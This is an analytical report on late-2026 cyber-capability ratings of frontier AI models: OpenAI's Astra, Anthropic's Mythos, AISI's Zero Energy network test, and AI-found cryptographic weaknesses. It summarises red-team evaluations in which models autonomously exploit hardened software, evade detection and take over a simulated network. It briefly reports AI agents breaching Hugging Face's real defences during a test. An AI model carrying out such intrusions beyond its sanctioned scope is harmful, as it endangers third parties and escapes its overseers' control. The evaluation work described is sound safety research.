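On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

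In a separate pause that began earlier, OpenAI stopped some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to secure its systems after the July breach of Hugging Face. Astra took no part in the breach. OpenAI says it held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI argued that the new safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

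The most relevant evidence for the rating came from experiments in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and common research tools. The experts could step in to keep the experiment safe and check results, but not to offer ideas or steer the search. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 helper agents at once.

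In the browser experiment, Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Their correction was a form of human help, but it probably made little difference, since an attacker would start with the official release. In the operating-system experiment, Astra succeeded within 12 hours.

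These results are good evidence that Astra can exploit some hardened software without guidance, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" hardened systems, because OpenAI describes only two such targets in detail. An internal test of 22 challenges gives some further support. The challenges are based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses in its own systems, and nearly all involve zero-days. Astra solved ten, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

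None of these tests included a company with a security team, so they say little about the attack condition.

In November, OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for approved security teams. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model finds and confirms exploitable flaws within limits researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same set-up.

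### Irregular's conclusion about the same model

Irregular, the security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, but none of the seven in the Elite tier. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges in total.

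The two conclusions may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI let Astra work on a browser for a total of 41 hours with many helpers, and long attempts often succeed where shorter ones fail. Seven challenges is also a very small sample, since a model with a 30% chance of solving each would fail all seven about 8% of the time. Still, Irregular is the only outside tester whose results OpenAI included in the cyber section of the system card, and its finding doesn't support a broad reading of the Critical rating.

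Some of Astra's successes would matter even to a careful company. Irregular reports that the model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and built a working exploit for it. Anyone who could reach such a server over a network could use the flaw to run commands on it. The latest release was also vulnerable, so installing every available update would not have helped.

Irregular's shorter tasks suggest that Astra had improved less at avoiding detection:

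| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

There were only 22 of these tasks across all three types, so the evasion figures must be based on just a few tasks. But the large gains on other tests may overstate how much more dangerous Astra is to a monitored company.

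### Anthropic's rating of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and said it had "yet to see novel offensive capability", but added that the model was "getting closer to Tier 2" as it completed more tasks autonomously. Despite the Tier 1 rating, Anthropic restricted the model's hacking abilities to vetted users.

The four capability tests in that system card all measure how well the model finds flaws or builds exploits. None requires it to run a complete operation or keep its access while defenders respond, which are the abilities Tier 2 covers. A model could therefore get top scores on all four without showing that it belonged in Tier 2. Anthropic also had evidence from its models' break-ins during testing. These used basic methods, which fits its view that its models lacked novelty.

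We cannot tell from the ratings of 1 September whether Astra was more dangerous than Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 might have met OpenAI's exploit condition if Anthropic had given it days to attack a complete browser. OpenAI's card describes no test of how well Astra could keep its access against a defender, so Astra might have fallen short of Anthropic's Tier 2.

Anthropic released the next model in the series in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the company limits access to vetted organizations. These limits show that Anthropic considers misuse a serious risk, but they do not amount to a Tier 2 rating, because the company had restricted Mythos 5.1 in the same way.

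### A network without a planted way in

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, with tests for assessing the Critical level. Two weeks later, AISI released a result more directly relevant to the attack condition.

The test uses a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), nobody deliberately planted a route through it, whereas on AISI's earlier ranges the agent could count on a series of weaknesses that led to the goal. Zero Energy's designers worked out how attackers might approach the network, and the design went through a security review.

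GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts, with no human help. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 74% to 100%, which suggests the model is reliable on this network. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also took over the network.

Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, that its safeguards were off and that no security team was watching. Because of the head start, the 12 out of 12 result may overstate the model's ability. The missing security team is a bigger limitation, because Zero Energy has the careful design of a hardened network but no one to respond to an alarm.

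Even so, this is the strongest result so far on a simulated network. It weakens the objection that models succeed only because testers leave them a path. Defenders would have had only hours to respond, as at Hugging Face.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

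### Weaknesses in cryptography

Hardened systems depend on cryptography to keep data secret and to check who is sending it. A weakness in the mathematics behind an encryption method affects every company that uses it, however well run.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two new attacks that its researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full cipher. Researchers often study such versions because they are easier to break. Neither attack affected systems in use.

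Outsiders can check some results of this kind more easily than others. As *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack is a subtler speedup. A computer-checked proof can help confirm it, but experts still have to check that the proof addresses the right statement.

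The findings the two companies disclosed on 5 December are more serious because they concern cryptography that protects the internet today. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's standards for encryption that resists quantum computers. They told the government about the weaknesses promptly and are withholding their methods.

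Officials had already caused some confusion. On 2 December, three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, issued its own notice describing "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's conflicting warnings rattled markets.

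The joint statement does not name an algorithm or specify how much computing power an attack would need, so outsiders cannot judge the weaknesses from it. But both companies had expected to take several years to move their systems to the new encryption standards, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Speeding up the move is expensive, which suggests that they do not consider the weaknesses minor.

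Discoveries like these are new, and attackers could use some of them, so they bear on whether models can develop a "novel offensive capability". They do not by themselves put a model in Anthropic's Tier 2, because an attacker would still have to turn the mathematical weakness into a practical method, get the right data or connection, and carry out the rest of the operation. It is also unclear from the joint statement how much of the work the models did without their researchers.

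The December findings came from unreleased models, so they do not show that Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1. The July findings are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that it had yet to see novel offensive capability, because five weeks earlier it had published two new attacks found with an older model. It may have meant only new ways of breaking into working systems, which would exclude both attacks. If so, Anthropic should say so in its definition, because the next such discovery may affect systems that people use.

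Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly note that there are also research labs outside the United States. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

### Official warnings and forecasts

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, publicly warned of AI-driven attacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The alliance told boards and executives that having security controls was not enough and that they had to be confident the controls would work in a real incident.

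Six months later, events have partly supported this. During a test, OpenAI's agents got through real defences at Hugging Face, and Google has since reported a fully automated attack by hackers. Neither is a known case of malicious attackers using AI alone to break into a hardened organization.

More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, signed an open letter with a similar message on 27 August. They warned that organizations had only months to prepare, and that hospitals and water treatment plants would face a great many threats as AI made hacking cheaper, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several signatories sell AI or security products and would gain if the letter increased spending on defence, but their models' test results also give them good reason for concern.

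Neither warning is easy to check, because "months" could mean three or twenty and neither includes an event that would show whether it had come true. They are better read as advice to act soon than as forecasts.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2‑Codex System Card* made a more testable prediction. That model had not reached the High level, but OpenAI expected others to do so "in the near future". In February 2026 it released a model that it treated as High, and about seven months later it rated another Critical. The prediction was right, though OpenAI assigns these ratings itself. Forecasts based on test scores have tended to underestimate the pace of progress, as AISI's time-horizon trends did.

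Sceptics have mostly questioned the companies' claims rather than the risk itself. Bruce Schneier's complaint that Anthropic withholds details about Mythos applies even more to the December cryptography findings. It applies less to Zero Energy, because a government institute ran that test on another company's models and published a paper about it.

### How much the ratings can tell us

Whether a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level depends mostly on what counts as "hardened", which the level's definition does not specify. In the browser and operating-system experiments, the term covered software with its protections switched on but not a company's security team.

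OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 card that its models could not attack "hardened" targets autonomously from start to finish, but its report on the Hugging Face breach described the systems that its agents had attacked as "hardened". Most of those agents ran on an unreleased research model, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. But if Hugging Face was hardened in the sense that OpenAI's framework intends, there is a strong case that the research model was Critical in July, weeks before OpenAI said the same of Astra.

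The meaning of "novel" is just as uncertain. Readers could disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face was a novel strategy or an ordinary intrusion that used some new flaws. The National Academies found that there is no widely accepted framework, so each company can settle such questions for itself.

The developers also have reasons to rate a model too low or too high. A high rating brings delays, stricter security and annoyed customers, but it also advertises the model to governments and security teams. The Critical rating led OpenAI to hold back training and restrict the model's use, which makes the rating more credible than a claim in a sales document. Outside tests are a better check than guessing at motives. Irregular's results support OpenAI's claim about new exploits in real software more than its claim about hardened targets.

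The thresholds also ask for more than a damaging attack needs. OpenAI's system card lists three kinds of catastrophe that its safeguards should prevent:

- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system
- the disruption of critical infrastructure, such as industrial controls
- a major intrusion into international finance with multibillion-dollar consequences

The Binance theft caused a loss on the scale of the third, and is not known to have required a model that could break hardened software. A Tier 1 model could help with much of the work in such a theft by writing convincing messages, sorting stolen data and running commands while a person makes the main decisions. A company would be mistaken to read "below Critical" or "Tier 1" as "unable to cause serious harm", even if the developer had applied its definition correctly.
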